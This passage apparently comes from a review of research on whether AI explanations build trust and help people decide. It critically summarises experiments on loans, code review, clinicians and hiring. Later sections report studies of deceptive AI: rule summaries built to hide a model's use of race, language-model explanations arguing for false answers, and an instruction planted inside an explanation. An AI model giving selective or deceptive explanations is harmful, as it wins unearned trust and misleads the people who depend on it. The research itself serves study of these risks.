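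Some of the scatter may come from the definition of trust, which is broad enough to include "Trust Enforcement", where someone pushes people to trust an AI instead of asking them to. The paper also calls the link "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, and "weak" is closer by the usual rules of thumb. The paper says that it excluded purely qualitative studies, which produce no numbers to average, but it counts 30 qualitative studies. It isn't clear where any correlations from those 30 studies came from.

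A correlation between perceived explainability and trust doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Someone who likes a system because it is fast may rate it highly on both. A system that is usually right may also seem easier to understand. To find out what explanations do, researchers have to add or remove them and see whether trust changes.

### Adding and removing explanations

Three recent experiments did this with very different systems.

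In Sunny's *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people played an online game in which an AI made recommendations about loan applications. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, the importance of each input, a more contextual account, or an explanation they could query.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to decide whether to accept changes to software. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Sometimes it gave only the recommendation, sometimes it added a list of comments, and sometimes it added both comments and detailed notes on particular pieces of code.

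In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed people charts that explained seven AI models, including one for credit risk. People saw each chart with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

All three experiments measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

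| Study | People | Comparison | Average trust | SMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunny | 15 | No explanation or an interactive one | 2.98 and 4.22 | 1.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | 34 | Recommendation only or full explanation | 3.41 and 3.99 | 0.8 |
| Truss and colleagues | 128 | Chart only or chart with text | 3.76 and 4.01 | 0.3 |

Trust rose in all three experiments, but it rose least in the largest one. Small studies reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so those that get published tend to overstate effects. The experiments also made different comparisons. Truss and colleagues' participants had the chart in both conditions, so the result shows the benefit of explaining the chart, which is itself an explanation.

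The loan game is closest to the bank's situation, but its result is very weak evidence. Each person saw only one of the four kinds of explanation, so each group had about four people. With so few, the 95% interval for the gap of 1.24 points would run from about 0.1 to 2.4. The paper also gives the number of loan scenarios as five in one place and 15 per AI system in another. It claims that 15 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but an experiment with four separate groups would need well over a hundred.

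The programmers each worked under all three conditions, so the study could compare each person's ratings with their own, which makes the comparison more precise. Average trust with comments alone was 3.77, which did not differ significantly from either of the other averages after Gao and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The only significant difference was that trust was higher with full explanations than with none. Part of that difference may come from the code, because the researchers meant to pair sets of code changes with kinds of explanation at random, but a faulty shuffling procedure made some pairings more common than others.

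Truss and colleagues have the best evidence of the three. They registered their plan in advance, and an earlier run with 63 other people and an older model produced a similar gain of 0.30 points. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but those 75 gained about as much trust as the full sample. (Truss and colleagues give the effect size as 0.39 because they divide by the standard deviation of each person's change.)

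But the researchers had told the model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy as well as explain the charts. One text, about an image that highlighted a possible fault on a circuit board, said that such images had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Reading that a system works well is a good reason to trust it, whether or not one understands it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the accuracy claims.

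Other studies also found that explanations increased trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores for an optimisation tool rose with explanations, whether these were rules, pictures or ordinary language. With rules, for example, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. People rated the tool at baseline and again with explanations, so some of the rise may come from getting used to it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who score sleep recordings gave an average trust rating of 7.3 to an AI without explanations and 8.8 to one with them, higher than the 8.4 they gave their own manual scoring. At least one of them seems to have trusted the AI more than their results justified.

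### No effect on doctors reading X-rays

The evidence on doctors and other clinicians is more mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two reported that they could raise or lower it depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or worse.

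Five of the ten studies were positive, but several of those were weak. One had only ten physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. A third asked people working in pathology whether explanations had increased their trust, which is close to a leading question, and 70% agreed. A fourth surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI more explainable tended to trust it more, but this is only another correlation.

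The largest experiment in the review, by Gaube and colleagues, found that explanations had no meaningful effect on trust. In the experiment, 223 doctors looked at X-rays with advice from an AI, and some also saw marks on the image that explained the advice. The marks did not make the doctors noticeably more confident in their own diagnoses, but they helped non-radiologists diagnose more accurately. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't change trust.

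*Can Explainable AI Foster Trust in a Customer Dialogue System?* (2022) reports a similar result from office work. Participants sent customers' requests to the right department with help from software that had already classified each request. They worked faster when the software explained its classification, but didn't trust it more.

### Feeling that one understands

One proposed reason explanations raise trust is that people trust what they feel they understand. Truss and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the gain in trust into a part that goes along with felt understanding and a part that doesn't. The written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of felt understanding went along with 0.682 extra points of trust. The product, 0.239, is nearly all of the total 0.255-point gain in trust. The remaining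 0.016 points could easily be due to chance.

These numbers fit the theory well, as does the finding that people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. But the researchers varied the text and could not vary people's understanding separately, so both ratings might have risen because a fluent text made people feel better about the whole system. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. Their self-reports may not be very reliable, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for ordinary users.

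Explanations that are easier to understand don't always improve people's opinion of the system. One of the studies in the clinicians review asked 41 medical practitioners about four kinds of explanation for an AI's chemotherapy recommendations. The practitioners found explanations based on similar examples or counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds, but did not consider the AI any more competent when it used them.

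### A disappointing grade

Explanations may matter most to people who have just received a result they didn't expect. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who had graded each other's essays. An algorithm combined the grades for each essay and adjusted for harsh or inaccurate graders. These learners were more like the refused loan applicant than a loan officer, because the algorithm set their own grades, which counted towards their certificates.

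Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to one of three levels of information. Some received their final grade with a single sentence. Others also read a short account of how the algorithm adjusts for bias and accuracy. The rest got this account, their peers' original grades and the adjustments made to them. All the learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a result as disappointing if it was more than two points below the learner's own estimate. The table shows the learners' average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

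| | One sentence | Procedure explained | Procedure and individual grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system more when they read about the procedure, but not when they also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec had predicted this from research on procedural justice, which suggests that people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the procedure fair. The extra numbers may have confused learners or drawn their attention back to the bad grade.

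Across all 103 learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. An experimenter who hadn't recorded expectations would have reported no effect, which may be one reason other studies disagree.

The result needs repeating with more people, because each level of information had only 30 to 39 learners even before Kizilcec divided them by expectation. The trust score was also an average of four answers, one of which was about how well learners understood the grading, so a clear explanation could raise the score just by helping them understand it. The account of the procedure closed the gap between the two groups partly because satisfied learners who read it reported less trust than those who got one sentence. Kizilcec treats the satisfied learners' trust as unaffected by the level of information, and the difference may well be chance.

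Expectations also came up in Sunny's interview study *Trust in Transparency* (2025), in which seven people from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends tried a mock loan system. They were most willing to trust explanations that seemed correct and consistent. One participant thought it made sense that the system accepted an income of 30,000 and rejected one of 25,000. Another doubted an explanation that ranked income above sex without showing by how much.

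A system's mistakes can violate people's expectations and lower their trust. *Trust Development and Explainability* (2024) studied 171 people who used a personalised assistant over time. Those who received a faulty recommendation trusted the assistant significantly less than those who did not, although it had been reliable until then. The effect of explanations was much less certain, with only a trend towards more trust when they were available, even among people who hadn't opened them. If the trend is real, it can't come from understanding what the explanations said. Simply having them available may have reassured people that nothing was being hidden.

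### The effort of reading

Explanations take time and concentration, which may make people like the system less. In the interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, medical staff skipped explanations that were long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tried to make explanations shorter by answering a narrower question. The agents are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences, such as one that fetches coffee. If someone asks why this agent picked up its own staff card, the complete answer has six parts, including that a colleague is not in her office. If they ask why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that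 it preferred to use it.

Winikoff found some evidence that people trusted the agent more when it gave the shorter, contrastive answers, as Miller's review of how people explain things to each other would suggest. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. If the study had compared only short and long explanations, Winikoff would have missed this and might have concluded that explanations build trust.

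Readers can also avoid the effort by skimming. Truss and colleagues' participants spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included the written explanation, and the difference may be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart. But if many barely read it, their higher ratings are weak evidence of how well it explained the model.

### What people say and what they do

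All the trust scores so far come from people's own reports. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (Faulhaber, Ni and Schmidt, 2021) measured trust with a questionnaire and also inferred it from behaviour. Forty people in virtual reality used a public transport assistant with a trip planner and a feature for requesting connections. The assistant gave explanations to only some of them. Explanations significantly raised the questionnaire trust scores, but not the trust inferred from behaviour.

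The study shows that a higher questionnaire score alone doesn't establish that people will act differently, but it doesn't prove that explanations left behaviour unchanged. If half of the participants received explanations, each group had 20 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for a few lines of explanation.

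In the code-review experiment, programmers reported the most trust when they saw full explanations, but they agreed with the AI most often when they saw only its comments. They followed its recommendation in 67% of cases without any explanation, 89% with comments and 77% with comments and detailed notes. The drop from 89% to 77% was not significant after correction, so it may be due to chance. But programmers expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, only when they could see the detailed notes. One accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's arguments seemed plausible but appeared to contradict its conclusion. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes an AI seem more credible but also gives people more to object to. The AI's recommendations were always right in this experiment, so the objections led to worse decisions, but they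 might have improved decisions if the AI had been less reliable.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which counterfactuals with a single value, such as an income of £45,000, did not significantly increase reliance on AI. Counterfactuals with a range of values did, but not when the researchers hid important inputs. The paper also mentions growing criticism of trust questionnaires, which people may misinterpret or answer in biased ways.

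The two kinds of measure are likely to differ, because a questionnaire measures a person's general impression of a system, while each decision concerns one output, about which the person may have their own opinion. The wording of the questions also matters. Gao and colleagues used a standard scale that includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Hardly any system is always correct, so a user who learned from an explanation where the system fails should score lower on this item, yet a developer who wanted the highest possible trust score would have to count that as a failure.

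A refused applicant has no recommendation to follow, so a study of their behaviour would have to measure something else, such as whether they apply again, complain or move to another bank. None of these experiments measured anything like this. The learners in Kizilcec's study had received a real and sometimes unwelcome decision, but Kizilcec recorded only what they thought of the grading immediately afterwards.

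## Do explanations help people tell when to trust AI?

People make better decisions with an AI that explains its answers than they do alone, but on average the explanations add very little to the benefit of seeing the answers. Explanations often make people more willing to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Most of the benefit comes from the answer

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people sorted cases into categories, and Haag compared the share they got right. People who had an AI with explanations did moderately better than people who had no help (standardised mean difference 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw the AI's answers without explanations (0.09).

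If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who has the AI's answers and explanations will score higher than a randomly chosen person without any AI about 64% of the time. They will score higher than someone who has only the AI's answers about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the answers would produce less than one extra correct decision per 100.

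Even this may overstate the gain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design distorted the result. For example, some studies didn't say how they assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants after assigning them. The table shows the gain over AI alone.

| Studies | SMD | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
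| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The worst studies report the largest gains. Without them, the average is no longer statistically significant, and in the studies at low risk of bias it is 0.05. (Haag calls the gain in the middle group significant, although its interval includes zero.)

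Feature attributions are the only type of explanation with a gain clearly above zero, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on whether it suits the task, so the same type can help in one setting and hinder in another. The result for counterfactuals is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because Wachter and colleagues wanted them to help the people affected by a decision, while these studies tested whether they help the person making it.

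Some comparison groups saw the AI's confidence score along with its answer, and Haag counted these groups as AI alone. If a confidence score is useful, explanations were compared against a higher standard in those studies.

### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

People's accuracy can rise slightly without their getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In many experiments the AI is much better at the task than the participants, so anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people guessing someone's income category were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its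 answers.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the review or, for the logic questions, gave a written argument.

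People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over the confidence score. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Likewise, in the earlier example of a hundred loan decisions, the user agreed with the AI more often but scored the same.

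A pilot with 150 people suggests how this happens. When the explanation highlighted only the words that supported the AI's answer, a reader could see the praise at the start of a beer review and stop before the complaint at the end. Highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but they did slightly worse overall than people who saw the evidence for only one. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy.

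### A convincing chart for a wrong score

Explanations should be most useful when they contain an error that anyone can see. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this by asking 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, judging by the ratings of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

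Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, including grades and English skills, had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores should have made the errors clear. One showed that an applicant's final grade and English had lowered their score, although their CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

People partly corrected the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from those scores by an average of about 27 points, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the reported correlation). The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. In a real company, charts like these could leave good candidates with ratings that are too low.

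Hunsicker and colleagues found that explanations made errors less noticeable, the opposite of what they had predicted. The analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not planned it as a test, so the result needs repeating. Every error was also large and in the same direction, and only about 40% of the participants had ever recruited anyone.

The participants may have followed the low scores more closely because they felt they knew where the scores came from. The charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5, but did not change how competent they considered the algorithm. Their answers therefore don't really support another possible reason for the result, that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

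A second experiment fits the idea about competence better. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and recorded when they changed their answer to match an AI's. About half saw explanations. The researchers looked especially at people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Perceived transparency had opposing effects. Among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these bad switches (−0.255 on a standardised scale). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs went along with more bad switches (adding 0.211 and 0.217 respectively). Overall, greater perceived transparency went along with slightly more bad switches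 (−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173).

Only the first link in this chain comes from a randomised comparison. The other links are correlations, because the researchers could control who saw explanations but not who found the AI competent. Explanations also raised perceived transparency only modestly. Multiplying the links together suggests that explanations increased bad switches by less than 0.1 standard deviations. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how explanations could mislead people than for estimating how often they do.

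### When checking is worth the effort

Accepting an answer without checking it can also be a sensible way to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. They point out that people rarely send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email, because the consequences of a bad reply are obvious.

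As a made-up example, suppose a right decision is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepts the AI's answer without checking it gets 8 points on average. Suppose also that a person who carefully checks the explanation, or carefully works out the answer alone, is right 95% of the time. Either method gives 9.5 points on average, minus the effort. In the table, working out the answer alone takes 1 point of effort for the easy task and 3.5 for the hard one. Checking the explanation takes 1 point of effort when it is easy to check and 2.5 when it is hard to check.

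| Situation | Accept unread | Check the explanation | Work it out alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task, explanation easy to check | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Hard task, explanation hard to check | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Hard task, explanation easy to check | 8 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Hard task, explanation hard to check, right decision worth 20 | 16 | 16.5 | 15.5 |

On the easy task, people take care with or without an explanation. In the second row, they accept the answer without reading it in both cases. An explanation changes their behavior only in the last two rows, where checking the explanation is the only careful option worth the effort.

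Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on those for harder mazes.

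This could account for many of the earlier failures. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, so checking it meant estimating the calories in each one and adding them up.

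Fok, who also worked on Bansal's experiments, goes further in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. According to the paper, most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. If this is right, better explanations will help in some settings, but in many others no explanation could help much.

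A proposed route through a maze is very easy to verify because anyone can trace it, but a loan recommendation is much harder. A feature attribution of "income minus 30" may accurately describe how the bank's network reached its recommendation, but the loan officer still can't check whether the applicant would have repaid. The officer can check details such as whether the income on file is correct, so explanations might expose mistakes in the data even if they don't help anyone judge the forecast. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, however, a list of the data reportedly made incorrect entries harder to spot.

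Fok also distinguishes two standards for whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. The first is based on the outcome, so following a wrong answer always counts against the person. The second depends on whether following the AI was a sensible strategy given what the person could have known. If a network is right 80% of the time and a loan officer has no better source of information, the officer might reasonably follow it in every case. That is appropriate by the second standard, but the officer's overreliance is 100% by the first, because they followed every wrong answer. Nearly all the experiments use the first standard, so a high rate of overreliance doesn't always mean that people were careless.

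The hiring study is hard to explain by effort alone. Comparing a chart with a one-page CV takes little effort, yet the charts made people correct the inaccurate scores less. Participants may not have bothered to check because nothing depended on their ratings. It's also possible that people don't think to check once they feel they understand.

### Readers who barely look

If people save effort where they can, many will skip explanations that seem unnecessary. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They had designed an experiment to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them.

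The participants predicted whether 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each student, they looked at data such as grades and debts, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's reasons as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The AI was right in about 73% of cases.

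In the second round of the experiment, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure exaggerates how little people read the explanations, because the instruction was in the easiest case of the set and the AI had just agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on the final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

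They still took the task seriously. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards, and people who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. But people who skim the explanation when the AI agrees with them can miss flaws in its reasoning, which accuracy scores don't measure. If a loan officer already plans to refuse an applicant and the AI also recommends refusal, the officer has little reason to read the explanation and won't notice that the AI relied on the applicant's postcode.

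Participants could tell only to some extent when the AI was right. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong.

The text was the most persuasive explanation for people with no previous experience of AI. They switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). Among people with AI experience who read the same kind of text, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%. With bar charts, the experienced group switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

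These comparisons are rough because Spillner and colleagues made them after the fact and did not test the differences between these small groups. The groups also saw different AI systems. People with no explanation or with highlights saw answers the researchers had chosen in advance, while people with charts or text saw the output of a real model, which may have made its mistakes on different students. This difference in systems could explain some of the text's apparent effect.

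Still, the text is the closest thing in these experiments to the written reasons a language model gives. Spillner and colleagues suspect from their own experience that people notice when a language model gives sources or reasoning but pay little attention to the content. The code-review experiment can't settle this because the AI never gave the programmers a wrong recommendation.

### Making people decide first

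If people skim because the AI has already done the work, asking them to answer first might make them more critical. An earlier experiment found that this reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But such interventions can also make people reject the AI's right answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that participants in that experiment did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

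Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two procedures using the same student data. Of 298 people, 152 saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 146 gave their own answer first. About half of each group saw explanations consisting of highlights and a list of the three most important factors.

Deciding first raised people's odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answers by roughly 58%. Explanations had no significant effect on this, whether or not people decided first. Spillner and colleagues had expected participants who didn't much care about the task to stick to their first answer. Instead, people who had already put effort into their own answer were more open to the AI's.

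This result is surprising enough to need repeating with other tasks. It is also not fully independent of the 2025 study, because the 146 people who decided first appear to be the same people as in that earlier study's first round. The task, the simulated AI and the sizes of the two groups (72 and 74) all match.

The explanations had very little chance of exposing a mistake. The researchers had chosen the AI's answers beforehand, including four wrong ones out of 15, and then listed the three facts about each student that best supported the answer, even when that answer was wrong. A real explanation method can reveal a mistake by pointing to something plainly irrelevant. The result applies to one-sided explanations and may not apply to ones that accurately reflect how an AI reached its answer.

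The AI helped the participants, but at the end they were right 73% of the time on average, the same as the AI alone.

### Ranges instead of single values

A different kind of explanation might work better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 236 people estimated the prices of houses in the Netherlands with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactuals, which described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less, using either single values or ranges. Others saw feature attributions or no explanation. The counterfactuals with ranges increased reliance on the AI.

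In the first part, people saw the AI's prediction and then estimated the real price. Errors were about 0.16 smaller on a standardised scale for those who had ranges than for those with no explanation. Single values and feature attributions reduced errors by 0.12 and 0.10, but these gains could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that ranges are superior, which goes beyond their evidence. Ranges were significantly better than no explanation but not significantly better than the other two kinds of explanation, and the gap between ranges and single values was only 0.04.

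Seeing ranges didn't help people understand how the model worked either. In the second part, participants had to guess what the AI would predict, and no group did better than the others. The increase in reliance came in the last part, where participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, without first seeing the AI's.

Choosing the AI more often was probably sensible on average, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But everyone used the same AI, so nobody tested whether people given ranges would have relied less on a worse one. An explanation that makes people choose the AI more often will look helpful whenever the AI is better than they are.

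### Finding out where one is weak

The most encouraging results come from experiments in which people learned about themselves from explanations. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents were asked to predict the listing prices of apartments. For each apartment, they could predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI, without knowing what the AI would predict. Before they started, half of the agents saw charts of how the AI's predictions generally depended on each feature of an apartment, such as its living space.

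The agents badly overestimated their own ability. Those who hadn't seen the charts expected 54% of their predictions to fall within 10% of the real listing price, but only 11% did. Those who had seen the charts were less overconfident, expecting 44% and achieving 14%. They also handed over 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for those who hadn't seen the charts.

Agents who had seen the charts also chose better which apartments to price themselves. Their average error on those apartments was about €290,000, compared with €478,000 for agents who hadn't seen the charts. To check whether the charts had simply made the agents better at pricing, the researchers had each agent decide whether to hand over one apartment before seeing any details about it. If the charts had improved the agents' pricing, errors should have fallen for these apartments too, but they didn't. So the agents had apparently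 become better at recognising which apartments they would misjudge.

In a second experiment, which was closer to the bank's situation, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. Those who saw how the AI generally reached its predictions left the AI to predict 59.1% of the loans, compared with 53.5% for the others, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Their confidence fell mainly if they noticed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For instance, a loan officer who had paid little attention to whether an applicant was a new customer might learn that the AI gave this a lot of weight and begin to doubt their judgement of new customers.

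Deciding whether to hand a case to the AI is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer, because the participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer. The charts did not significantly change how accurate they expected the AI to be overall. The explanations improved decisions by showing people where their own judgement was weak. Few of the other experiments tried to measure this effect.

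The improvement also depended on the AI being more accurate than the people using it. The estate agents who saw the charts had an average error of €184,000 across all apartments, including those they handed over to the AI. The AI's average error would have been €114,000 if it had priced every apartment. In the loan experiment, people lost some confidence even on the loans that people usually judge correctly, where they were already underconfident. If the bank's network were less accurate than its loan officers, the same loss of confidence could lead the officers to hand over loans they would have judged better themselves.

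## Can explanations win trust that a system has not earned?

An explanation can persuade people to trust a bad system even if the explanation is empty, leaves out the most important fact, or argues for something false. This makes explanations useful to a company that wants more trust than its system deserves.

### A reason with nothing in it

In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 93% when the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information, and 94% when the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush.

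*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people used a mock app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used her details to work out calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was.

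| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny, and Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them statistically. If empty explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a gap as large as zero versus four would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

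The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that people would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. This was relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would hurt her diet a lot. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her. They may have responded more to the unsupported promise than to the word "because".

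Poor explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions were less likely to follow the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuition.

### A summary that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation leaves out something people would object to. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants to build a model that predicted who would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. Law students had told them that such a model should ignore race and gender and consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and they deliberately built theirs to do the opposite.

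They then wrote three short sets of rules that summarised the model's decisions. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of the summaries.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Would deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
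| Summary with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. The students who saw summaries also knew that the summaries showed only correlations.

All three summaries would pass a check that compared their decisions with the model's. Two of them could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant contain much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can even match a model's decisions in every case and still hide which inputs the model uses. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a rule about one gives the same decisions as a rule about the other. To find out which one the model uses, someone has to test cases where they differ, for example by changing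 only a defendant's race.

The researchers designed both the model and the summaries to produce this result. The experiment shows that selective explanations can win unearned trust from people with relevant training, but it did not measure how often companies use them.

### Arguments for false answers

Language models can write a convincing argument for almost any conclusion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

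A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the damage came from the verdict, but the explanation made it over 40% larger for both kinds of headline.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not originally planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If most people start out roughly right, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings.

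(An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia questions. One of its examples treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so the "honest" explanation, about matte black paint, is false and the "deceptive" one is correct. Each of the researchers had checked the explanations independently.)

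In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer language model. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was wrong on 30 of them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and on average they rated wrong answers only 0.37 points lower than right ones. The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert's.

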